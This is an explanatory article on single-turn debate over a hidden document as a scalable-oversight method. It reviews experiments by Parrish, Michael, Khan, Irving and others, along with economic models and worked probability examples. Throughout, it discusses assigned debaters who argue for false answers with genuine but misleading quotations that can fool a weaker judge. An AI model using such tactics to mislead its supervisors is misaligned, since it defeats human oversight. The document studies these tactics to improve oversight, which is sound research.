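# Single-turn debate over a hidden document

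## What is single-turn debate over a hidden document?

Single-turn debate is a procedure in which a judge answers a question about a document they have not read. Two people who have read it argue for opposite answers. Each writes one argument, supported by short quotations from the document, and neither replies to the other. The judge reads both arguments and picks an answer. This is difficult because the person arguing for the wrong answer can also quote the document. An official faces the same difficulty when they must rule on a dispute over a long report they have no time to read, and hear about it only from two parties who each want to win.

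Researchers took up the procedure because of a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, to train two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Their central claim is that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They also proposed that when a question comes with more material than a person can take in, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, the debaters show the judge small pieces of it. A document that the judge has not read is a small-scale case of this. This kind of work is called scalable oversight, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, describe as the problem of supervising AI systems reliably once they become more capable than their supervisors. In the experiments, whoever has read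 the document stands in for the more capable system, and the judge stands in for the supervisor.

### One argument each

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the procedure with freelance writers as debaters and online crowdworkers as judges.

1. The experimenters took a question about a text of roughly 5,000 words, together with the correct answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer had to be tempting. Either at least three of five people skimming against the clock had fallen for it, or more than half of the people who had read the whole text had named it the best decoy.
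2. They assigned a writer to each answer. Writers did not choose their side, defended right and wrong answers about equally often, and learned which was which only afterwards.
3. Each writer read the whole text and wrote an argument of at most 500 characters. With it went one to three snippets, verbatim excerpts of at most 250 characters, which the writer picked out by highlighting them in the text. The two arguments were independent of each other.
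4. The judge read the question and both answers at leisure, then started a 90-second clock. The text, the arguments and the snippets appeared together. Clicking on a snippet scrolled the text to the place it came from.
5. When the clock ran out, all of this vanished, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose.

Writers and judges both had a financial incentive to do well. A writer earned ten cents each time a judge chose their argument for a correct answer, and fifty cents if the argument was for a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Judges earned fifteen cents per task and another forty cents if they chose the correct answer.

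At an ordinary 250 words a minute, a judge would need about twenty minutes to read the text alone, far more than the ninety seconds allowed. Even the debate can take longer than ninety seconds to read, because two full-length arguments with three full-length snippets each come to 2,500 characters, or more than 400 words. Most debates were shorter than that (the average argument came with 2.4 snippets), but a judge who read everything the debaters offered would have little time left to check any of it against the text.

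To isolate the effect of the arguments, Parrish and colleagues gave other judges either the text and snippets without arguments or the text alone. The snippets raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not clearly raise it further.

### Si Pond and the gold watch

One question from the experiment is about *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), a science fiction story in which Seymour "Si" Pond, a celebrated space pilot, retires after six trips and goes to Manhattan to spend his money. The question, with its English slightly corrected, is what clearly showed Si's humility. One answer is that he did not realise he would be considered a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a bar. The other is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

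The writer defending the Kudos Room answer argues that Si idealizes the place and feels humbled to be there. In the first snippet, he sips a drink and reflects that this was the sort of thing he had dreamed about alone in his spacecraft. In the second, a young woman named Natalie notices his space pin, and Si, disconcerted, hesitantly says yes. In the third, she marvels at meeting Seymour Pond just like that. Gratified, he tells her to call him Si and thinks he has never seen anyone so beautiful. The writer concludes that Si plays down his fame and is as star-struck as she is.

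The writer defending the banquet answer argues that Si lived among people who valued high living and symbols of prestige, and that he cared about neither. In the first snippet, other people think his income is too small to live on decently, but Si does not share their standards. In the second, he reasons that retiring on very little is better than making two or three more trips for a higher standard of living. In the third, he wishes for a more tangible reward than a gold watch, as generations of recipients had before him.

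The correct answer is the Kudos Room. A judge could understandably miss it, because the banquet writer's quotations show a man who wants little, which is one thing people mean by humility. But the disputed answer is about Si's behaviour at the banquet, and the three snippets are only about his views on money and watches. Preferring something more tangible to a gold watch is also not obviously humble.

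The Kudos Room writer's case also has weaknesses. Being dazzled by a beautiful woman has little to do with humility, and a man who is gratified at being recognised does not sound especially modest. The case rests mostly on reading one word in the second snippet, "disconcerted", as surprise at his own fame. A careful reader might work this out in ten minutes, but the judge has only a minute and a half. Nobody points out the gap in the banquet argument either, because the Kudos Room writer, who is best placed to do so, never saw that argument.

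### Where the questions come from

The Si Pond question comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that most of the later experiments also use. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Two groups then checked every question. Five people saw the question, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and then had five more seconds to answer. Another three to five read the entire text without a time limit, answered, and reported whether the question had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues removed questions that most of the untimed readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, and those on which no answer won a majority, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

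The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the timed checkers got wrong. On a fresh sample, the majority answer of three new readers who read the whole text was right for 89.1% of the hard questions. A helpful debate should close this gap between hurried readers and those who read the whole text.

The answer to a hard question usually depends on only part of the story. The untimed readers judged that about four in five hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only about one in four needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test suite that reused 202 of the questions and corrected or deleted faulty ones, also reports that extracted paragraphs are enough to solve most of them. This suits a protocol in which debaters quote the story, and it means that much of the judge's handicap is not knowing where to look.

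Of the 381 texts in QuALITY, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of these are science fiction. Fiction is a large advantage for debate experiments because a judge who hasn't read the story can't know from general education what Si Pond did in the Kudos Room, whereas a judge who knew tax law could answer a question about it without relying on the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct before either debater had written anything. In 91% of debates, the judge gave a probability between 45% and 55%.

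A judge who hasn't read the story may still have some information about the answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people and AI models answer with only the question and the two options. The models got 48% right, which is about chance, and the people got 60%, so the wording of the options may give a little away. An AI judge might also remember the story from its training data. The stories are free online, and Michael and colleagues thought the training data of GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used as a debater, probably included them. That is fine for a debater, which is supposed to know the story, but it would spoil the experiment if the judge remembered it.

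### Skimming the text, or never seeing it

Experimenters have kept judges from the document in two ways. One is to give them the full text but too little time to read it. Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds, and a follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. The other way is to withhold the text entirely, so that the judge sees only what the debaters quote. Michael and colleagues let each debater write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so one round could reveal on average at most 1.8% of the story.

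A judge who can skim the document can look for the answer by searching for a likely word and reading around it, so the debaters' arguments have to improve on what the judge could find alone. The judge can also read a quoted snippet in context to see whether the next sentence reverses it. When the document is hidden, the judge can do neither and depends completely on the debaters.

Because of that dependence, the debate fails if debaters can forge quotations. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody ever reveals the coin. Khan and colleagues therefore had software check each quotation against the story and mark it as verified only if it matched, and they told judges to trust nothing else. A match proves only that the words occur in the story, so the banquet writer's snippets would all pass.

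Withholding the text creates an information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters know something the judge does not. This is a convenient but incomplete stand-in for the difference between an advanced AI system and its human supervisor. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that such a system would probably also surpass people in reasoning and general knowledge. So they added tasks with a capability gap, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is the weaker model.

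### Rebuttal, consultancy and judge accuracy

Single-turn debate has no rebuttals, which are later turns in which a debater answers the opponent's argument. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), by contrast, AI debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then wrote a second speech after reading both. In a debate over why a family in a story is travelling, one debater quotes the grandfather's boast of having made a hundred million dollars as proof that the family is travelling for profit. The opponent's second speech dismisses the boast as the old man's personal grievance, an objection that the judge in a single-turn debate would have had to think of unprompted.

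To find out whether an opponent helps, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to the ordinary situation of deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer. Consultancy is a harsher test, because few people would keep using a model that argued for falsehoods half of the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably not very hard to beat for this reason.

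Arnesen and colleagues devised a tougher comparison, double consultancy. Two consultants argue for the two answers without seeing each other's case, and one judge reads both. This is very close to single-turn debate, except that each consultant made two speeches and had trained only to persuade a judge who heard no other side. The writers in the single-turn experiment earned their bonuses from judges who also saw a rival argument. Results from double consultancy are therefore directly relevant to what independent arguments can do without rebuttal.

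All these experiments can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. With two options, guessing yields 50%. In consultancy, always believing the consultant also yields 50%, because experimenters average over cases where the consultant defends the right answer and cases where it defends the wrong one.

The most similar recent protocol is the "openings-only" debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One AI system solves a programming or logic problem, a second says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. As in single-turn debate, there are no rebuttals, but there is also no hidden document, and the second system is free to agree with the first.

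| Experiment | Who argues | Who judges | What the judge may see | Turns per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Freelance writers | Crowdworkers | Arguments, snippets and the full text for 90 seconds | 1 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Freelance writers | Freelance workers | Arguments, counter-arguments, snippets and the full text, up to 5 minutes per judgment | 2 |
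| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters; GPT-4 in some debates | People, who may ask questions | Arguments and verified quotes | Until the judge stops |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People and AI models | Arguments and quotes marked verified or unverified | 3 |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | AI models, mostly weaker | Arguments and quotes on some tasks, the same material as the debaters on others | Fixed in advance |
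| Arnesen and colleagues | An AI model trained to win debates | An AI model | Arguments and verified quotes | 2 |
| Elasky and colleagues, openings-only | An AI proposer and an AI critic | A weaker AI model | The full problem, the proposed solution and the critic's view | 1 |

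## Why might two opposing arguments reveal what the document says?

The hope that single-turn debate brings out the truth rests on four premises:

- The text contains evidence for the true answer that is short enough to quote.
- Nobody can forge a quotation.
- Both debaters want to win, and work at it.
- The debater with the false answer cannot find evidence that looks equally good.

If all four hold, the judge only has to compare the quotations and side with the better ones.

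### How well do the premises hold?

Many questions can be settled with short evidence, but that evidence can still be much longer than a snippet. Most hard QuALITY questions need less than a third of the story, which can still be up to about 1,700 words, while a snippet holds a little over forty. Michael and colleagues also dropped the questions that seemed to need only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might have settled them. Their experiment therefore tests debate on the questions that short evidence is least likely to settle.

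The honest debater also has to find the evidence. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates between people in which the judge chose wrongly, and found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of them. Most of these debaters belonged to a university debating team, and they could read the whole story. Freelance writers with a single turn may well miss more.

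Verified quotes take care of forgery, though not of genuine quotations that mislead.

Experimenters use bonuses or leaderboards to make debaters want to win. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their own answers, and the two may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The experimenters here instead assign one debater to lie because they want to know whether an honest debater beats a determined liar. If so, a system that learns to win debates should learn to be honest.

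The doubtful premise is the remaining one, about the false side's evidence. There is no general reason for a story to contain less apparent support for a wrong answer than for a right one, because the amount depends on the question. If a story mentions only one date, a debater defending a different date has nothing to quote. But a debater defending a wrong answer about what showed Si Pond's humility may well find passages to quote, and the single-turn experimenters deliberately chose wrong answers that had already tempted other readers.

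### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues give a broader reason to expect the truth to win. They claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, though they say only experiments can establish whether this is true in a given setting. Where it is true, they expect two skilled debaters to both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would let the opponent win easily.

Refuting is easier than lying partly because an informed opponent knows where to look. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet a hundred requirements and violates one, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the violation. An opponent who has checked the whole schedule can point it out.

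Single-turn debate keeps only part of this advantage. Each debater knows which answer the opponent has to defend, so they can attack that answer and the evidence they expect to see, but they can't respond to the opponent's actual argument because they haven't read it. A dishonest debater can therefore mislead the judge with a quotation from an obscure part of the story, unless the judge notices something wrong.

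The judge can also infer less from a debater's silence in a single-turn debate than in one that allows replies. Irving and colleagues describe a game about a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which only the debaters can see. The debaters can say anything about the photograph, but each can reveal only one pixel to the judge. If Alice falsely says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can accept that the spot is green. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, as long as the players were competent.

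Going unanswered makes a claim more credible only if the opponent heard it and could have replied. In a single-turn debate, neither side can reply. With replies, the two sides can narrow their dispute to a claim that is easy to verify, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls zooming in. In theory, each extra turn lets the same judge settle harder questions.

### Did the crew land on Mars?

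A simple model helps clarify what quotations can and can't do. A judge must answer a yes/no question about a hidden text of *n* characters. One debater argues for yes and the other for no. Each may reveal excerpts totaling at most *k* characters, where *k* is much smaller than *n*. (In Michael and colleagues' study, *n* averaged 27,700 and *k* was 250 per turn.) The judge sees the question and both sets of excerpts, then picks an answer. The model leaves out the debaters' own words because the judge can't check them.

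An excerpt *proves* an answer if that answer is correct in every possible text that contains the excerpt.

Suppose the question is whether the crew landed on Mars, and the narrator always states facts plainly. If the crew landed, the text contains a sentence like "the crew landed on Mars", which is 23 characters long. The yes side quotes it and wins. If the crew did not land, the text contains no such sentence and nobody can forge one, so the yes side has no quote to support its answer.

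The no side has no equivalent passage to quote. A story in which the crew never lands on Mars may not say so anywhere, because it describes what they did instead. Proving that no landing happens would then require quoting the entire text, which is far longer than *k*. The judge must instead infer that the crew never landed from the fact that the yes side would have quoted a landing if there were one.

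The strength of this inference depends on the probability *p* that the yes side finds the sentence when it exists. If both answers are equally likely at the start and the yes side produces nothing, the probability that the crew never landed is 1/(2 − *p*). That is 67% if *p* is 50%, 83% if *p* is 80%, and 95% if *p* is 95%. Legal tribunals reason in a similar way. *Shifting the Burden of Proof*, an article on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, notes that adjudicators sometimes draw conclusions from the absence of evidence they would have expected to see.

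But the judge rarely knows *p*. The yes side may have produced nothing because there was no landing, or because they skimmed the passage that describes it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines the general problem. Economists call the inference from silence "unraveling", and it breaks down when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows.

In this simple case, the judge would do just as well hearing only the yes side. An opponent becomes useful when the narrator speaks less plainly.

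Suppose the crew never leaves Earth but trains in a simulator, and the story describes the exercise as if it were real. The yes side quotes "the crew landed on Mars". The words are in the text, so software marks the quotation as verified, and a judge who relies on it gets the wrong answer. By the definition above, the sentence was never proof, because a text could contain both the sentence and a simulator. That definition is so strict that hardly any sentence in fiction would meet it.

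The no side can rebut this by quoting a passage two pages later, in which an instructor switches the simulator off. In a single-turn debate, they have to include that passage without having seen the yes side's argument. This is feasible if the simulator scene is the only thing in the story that resembles a landing, because a careful reader will expect the yes side to quote it. But suppose there are five false landings, including a dream and a film, and the no side has room to explain away only two. The yes side needs to quote only one, and if they choose it at random, it will go unanswered three times out of five. If the no side could reply, they would only have to explain the landing the yes side had picked.

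The simulator passage can also mislead. The crew might train in a simulator in the opening chapter and land on Mars in the last one, in which case the no side is the one quoting out of context. Michael and colleagues showed judges all the quotations in the order they occur in the story, which would help here, but the judge still wouldn't know what happens between them.

### What economists know about interested parties

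Economists have long asked whether a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who each want a particular decision. Much of this work assumes that information is verifiable, meaning the parties can leave things out but can't misstate them. This roughly describes a debater with verified quotes.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if they reason well about the parties' strategies, know what the parties want and know which facts matter. The judge in the plain version of the Mars story is in this position. Competition doesn't generally make up for a lack of this sophistication or knowledge, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and two debaters' interests are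 completely opposed.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the central condition: if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is, all the information is revealed. Debate meets this condition by design, since each answer has a defender. But the defender must also be able to show that the answer is true, and the no side in the Mars story cannot do that within *k* characters.

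*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. In the paper's model, hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. When neither party has shown anything conclusive, the arbitrator can still rule against the party that would be expected to have evidence if its claim were true.

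The Mars story shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that landings and non-landings are equally common, that the yes side finds a true landing 80% of the time when there is one, and that there are no simulators. Then neither side has a proof in 60% of debates. A judge who tosses a coin in those cases is right 70% of the time overall, while one who puts the burden of proof on the yes side and answers "never landed" is right 90% of the time.

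In Shin's model the two parties have independent information, whereas both debaters have read the same text and may differ only in what they notice. In the working paper that preceded the article, Shin (1997) also found increasing returns to a party's information, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more a further improvement is worth. If this carries over to debate, a careless debater makes the judge's decision a good deal worse.

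*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes a different argument for opposing sides, based on effort. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the model, gathering information takes effort, the employer can't observe how hard anyone works, and pay can depend only on the employer's final decision. Under these assumptions, two advocates with opposed interests are better than one unbiased investigator, because they either produce more information or cost the employer less. The single-turn experiment fits these assumptions fairly well, since finding good snippets in 5,000 words is tedious, nobody watched the writers do it, and their bonus depended on the judge's choice.

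These results don't mean that competition always helps. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its own drug works but not how well its rival's does. Each drug works for one customer in five. Half of all customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Both therefore stay silent, even though each would sell to 34% if both revealed. The problem goes away if each company can reveal the truth about the other's drug. Debaters don't have this problem, because either of them can quote any passage in the story.

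Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that neither side can obscure the other's information with useless messages, which is easy to do when the judge has only ninety seconds. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding another party can leave the decision-maker worse off if disclosing information is costly.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) contains the model closest to a judge comparing snippets. Its adversarial judge uses the difference between the most favourable evidence from each side, while its inquisitorial judge averages a neutral sample. Neither method is always better. The right comparison for debate is therefore often a neutral selection of passages, and an experiment without one can't show that any gain in the judge's accuracy came from the opposition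 between the debaters.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the debater with the true answer finds a convincing quotation 80% of the time and the debater with the false answer does so 30% of the time, independently. If both quotations are convincing, the judge can't tell which one is misleading.

In consultancy, the judge's best policy is to believe an adviser who has a convincing quotation and disbelieve one who doesn't. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the adviser has the true answer and 70% of the time when the adviser has the false one, so accuracy is 75%.

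In debate, only the true side has a convincing quotation 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), and only the false side has one 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). In the remaining 38% of debates, both have one or neither does, and the judge guesses at random. Accuracy is 56% plus half of 38%, which is again 75%.

So the opponent has added nothing to accuracy. In general, if the true side succeeds with probability *p* and the false side with probability *q*, both procedures give an accuracy of (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, because the other side's case never overturns the judge's verdict. A judge who has heard one convincing quotation is 73% sure of that answer. If the opponent then has nothing, the judge becomes 90% sure. If the opponent also has a convincing quotation, the judge returns to 50% and may as well keep the original answer.

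Debate gives the judge a better idea of when to trust the verdict. In 62% of debates only one side is convincing, and the judge gets 90% of these right. The other 38% are ties, and the judge can tell that they are. In consultancy the judge is never more than 78% sure of any verdict. If the judge can hand the ties to someone who has time to read the document and always answers correctly, overall accuracy rises to 94%. A judge in consultancy who hands over the same number of cases, choosing the least certain ones, reaches only about 85%.

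The 90% figure depends on whether one side finds something being independent of whether the other does. But the story may be misleading on some questions, so that the false side finds something on the very questions where the true side finds nothing. Then 90% of debates look clear, but the judge gets only 78% of those right, and overall accuracy is still 75%. A judge who sees only the debates cannot tell which of these cases holds.

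Debate can also improve accuracy if evidence comes in more than two strengths. Suppose the true side finds no evidence 20% of the time, weak evidence 30% and strong evidence 50%. For the false side, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. The table gives the probability of each combination and the outcome if the judge sides with the stronger evidence.

| | False side has none | False side has weak | False side has strong |
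|---|---|---|---|
| True side has none | 10%, tie | 8%, wrong | 2%, wrong |
| True side has weak | 15%, right | 12%, tie | 3%, wrong |
| True side has strong | 25%, right | 20%, right | 5%, tie |

The judge decides correctly in 60% of debates, decides wrongly in 13% and guesses at random in 27%, for an accuracy of 73.5%. Accuracy in consultancy is only 70%. Advisers with the false answer give weak evidence more often (40%) than advisers with the true answer (30%), so the judge does best to believe only advisers who give strong evidence. The judge then decides correctly for 50% of advisers with the true answer and 90% of those with the false answer.

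The whole difference comes from debates in which one side has weak evidence and the other has none. A judge in consultancy would reject either side, but a judge who sees both can tell that weak evidence is better than none, and is right 65% of the time. Here the second argument changes the verdict, which it never did with only two strengths of evidence. But the gain is only 3.5 percentage points, which an experiment with a few hundred judgments could easily miss. It also requires a judge who can reliably distinguish weak evidence from none, which is hard to do in a hurry.

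### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an early test that used software in every role and no language. They replaced the document with images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The judge was a classifier they had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. It picked the right digit out of ten 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

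Irving and colleagues then let two debaters choose the pixels. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until they had revealed six or four in total. Neither could lie about a pixel. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. The debaters were untrained. A search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge itself, so both debaters had very good information about what would sway it. For every image, the liar argued for each of the nine wrong digits in a separate game, and the honest debater lost the image if any of them won.

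When the liar had to name a wrong digit before either debater revealed a pixel, the honest debater still won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong guess by the judge, those figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Commitment helps the honest debater because it then knows what it has to disprove, and can choose pixels that fit, for example, a 5 but not a 3. Debate over a document has the same feature, since the experimenters assign both answers in advance.

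The digit game was not single-turn, however. Each debater saw the opponent's pixels before adding another, which favors whoever moves second. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, it won 68.4% moving second and 51.0% moving first. Seeing the opponent's evidence seems to matter most when the opponent can still change its claim.

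The successful lies were concentrated on two digits, with 5s easily passed off as 8s and 4s as 9s. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An 8 has ink in places where a 5 has none, but the honest debater wasn't allowed to show the judge an empty spot. The no side in the Mars story has the same problem, because the decisive fact is that something isn't there.

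The improvement over random pixels is large, but random pixels are a weak baseline. Irving and colleagues did not test a single helper who chose informative pixels without an opponent, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of opposition from the benefit of choosing pixels sensibly. The debaters also couldn't use words to explain their pixels or persuade the judge, which removes much of what makes debate between people risky.

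### One sentence for each answer

A year later, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used text instead of pixels. The text came from RACE and DREAM, two sets of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four options per question, while DREAM has dialogues and three options. Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible. An earlier attempt with the SQuAD dataset had not worked because the software could learn to make a case only for the correct answer.

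Each answer got its own "evidence agent", a program that picks sentences from the passage to convince a judge model of that answer. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge model and kept the one that most raised the model's probability for their answer. Others had learned to predict which sentence that would be. Perez and colleagues then showed people the question, the options and a single sentence an agent had picked, without the rest of the passage. They used 100 questions from each dataset and collected five answers for every combination of question, option and agent.

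On RACE, the best agent got people to choose its answer 74.6% of the time when the answer was right and 31.1% when it was wrong, close to the 80% and 30% in the worked example. Most of this gap was there even without evidence, since people who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time, a difference of 37 points. The agent's sentences added only 7 points to the gap, because they also nearly doubled how often people chose the wrong answer it argued for.

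The results on DREAM are more encouraging. One of the strongest agents raised the share choosing a right answer from 43.3% to 82.5%, but the share choosing a wrong answer only from 28.4% to 34.6%. So the premise that the false side has worse evidence held much better for DREAM than for the other set of exam questions, even though teachers wrote both.

The judge models were easier to fool than people. In one DREAM dialogue, a man and a woman talk about how life might change over the next fifty years, and the question is what they are discussing. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. For each option, an agent found a sentence that made the judge model more than 99% confident in it, so a judge that hears only one side can become nearly certain of a wrong answer.

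Perez and colleagues also let the agents compete. Each agent picked a sentence to support its own answer, and people answered the question from the combined sentences. The agents didn't reply to each other, so this is close to a single-turn debate with snippets instead of arguments.

| What people saw | Correct on RACE | Correct on DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
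| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences most similar to the question, by a simple word-based measure | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences that people picked without regard to the answers | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences from the best competing agents | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

People who saw about a fifth of the passage did roughly nine-tenths as well as those who saw all of it. This is stronger evidence that quotations help than that competition does, because sentences that people had picked neutrally worked just as well. The agents' figures are also from the best of eight agents on each dataset. The worst scored 65.7% on RACE and 70.0% on DREAM, below the simple word-based measure.

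The quality of a neutral selection depends on the person or program that makes it, and debate is meant to work without anyone the judge can trust. Competing agents that match a neutral human are therefore useful if no neutral human is available. But a fifth of a short exam passage is a much larger share than the 1.8% of a story that Michael and colleagues allowed per round. The agents also could not add words of their own, so they could neither support a misleading sentence with a misleading explanation nor explain why a sound one mattered.

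## What did the first human experiment find?

The debaters in Perez and colleagues' experiment were programs that could only select sentences from the document. Parrish and colleagues used human debaters, who selected sentences and also argued from them. Seeing both sides' selected sentences raised the judges' accuracy by roughly six percentage points. Adding the arguments did not raise it further and may have lowered it slightly.

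### Fourteen writers

Parrish and colleagues advertised for writers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 112 people applied. Twenty-four completed a paid trial, in which they studied ten model arguments about one text and then wrote ten of their own about another. Two of the researchers scored every trial on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the snippets were, and how closely a judge would have to read. They hired the 14 writers with the best scores.

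Each writer received up to 26 texts, with about 14 questions per text. Writers earned $18 per text plus bonuses, and Parrish and colleagues estimate that each text took an hour. After each round, writers could see how many judges had chosen each of their arguments, so they had a chance to learn what worked.

The bonuses averaged $7.43 per text. With five pilot judges ruling on each question, a writer would earn about that much if judges picked the right answer 73% of the time. At that rate, an argument for a wrong answer earned its writer about 68 cents, and an argument for a right answer about 36 cents. Persuading one more judge earned a writer five times as much when the argument was for a wrong answer. Someone who had read the whole story could usually tell whether they were arguing for the right answer, so a writer short of time had good reason to spend it on the misleading arguments.

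There is little sign that this put the right answers at a disadvantage. For a later study, Parrish and colleagues graded the arguments on four randomly chosen texts from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a better argument. Arguments for right answers averaged 7.5 and arguments for wrong answers 7.2. The graders belonged to the research team, but two of them graded each argument independently, and their scores usually differed by less than two points.

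### 194 judges

The judges were recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Applicants first took a test with ten questions about five short passages. Of the 400 who took it, 249 passed the 90% threshold, and 194 of those judged debates. Judges found out immediately after each answer whether it was right. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

About one task in ten was an attention check. Judges who had only the text got a question they could answer with a quick keyword search. For judges who also had snippets or arguments, Parrish and colleagues put material from a different question about the same story under the wrong answer, so that it was plainly off topic. Judges who had done at least five checks and got fewer than 60% right could not continue. This rule excluded only 6.2% of judges, and the median score on the checks was 88.9%.

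These checks mattered because the pay alone did little to discourage guessing. Including the bonus, a judge who tossed a coin could expect 35 cents per task, and one who was right 70% of the time could expect 43 cents. Tossing a coin takes a few seconds, so guessing would have paid far more per hour. Few judges can have done this, since the median time per task was about a minute.

### What each comparison isolates

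Judges worked in three conditions: *text-only*, *snippets* (the text and both writers' snippets) and *full-debate* (the text, the snippets and the arguments). Three judges answered each question in each condition. Judges switched between conditions over three rounds, in a random, balanced order, and nobody judged the same question twice. Differences in accuracy between conditions are therefore unlikely to come from one condition having better judges or easier questions.

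The difference between text-only and snippets shows how much the quotations help the judge, and the difference between snippets and full debate shows how much the writers' own words help once the judge has the quotations.

Nobody saw arguments without snippets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arguments would have helped on their own. Nobody saw passages picked by a neutral reader either, because the snippets all came from writers who were paid to win. Each snippet appeared under the answer it was meant to support. The snippets condition is therefore a small debate in which both sides may quote the document but not argue, much like the contest between Perez and colleagues' programs.

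### Snippets helped and arguments did not

An appendix to the paper gives accuracy in each condition. It groups the questions by who had found the wrong answer tempting before the experiment: people who skimmed the text, people who read all of it, or both.

| Whom the wrong answer had tempted | Text only | Snippets | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
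| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, judges did best with snippets alone. About half of the questions belong in the first row, and Parrish and colleagues don't say how the rest divide between the other two. Whatever the split, snippets raised overall accuracy by 4.6 to 7.6 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

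The paper's main figure shows the same ordering in how many of the three judges got each question right. Unanimous correct verdicts and correct majorities were both most common with snippets and least common with the text alone.

The title *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans* is a little too negative if the snippets count as part of the debate. Judges who had the full debate were between 2.4 and 4.5 points more accurate than judges who had only the text, although the arguments themselves didn't help.

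Even with the snippets, judges were far less accurate than the untimed readers in Pang and colleagues' study, whose majority answer was right for 89.1% of hard questions. The snippets narrowed the gap by perhaps a quarter, but the comparison is rough because those readers chose among four answers instead of two.

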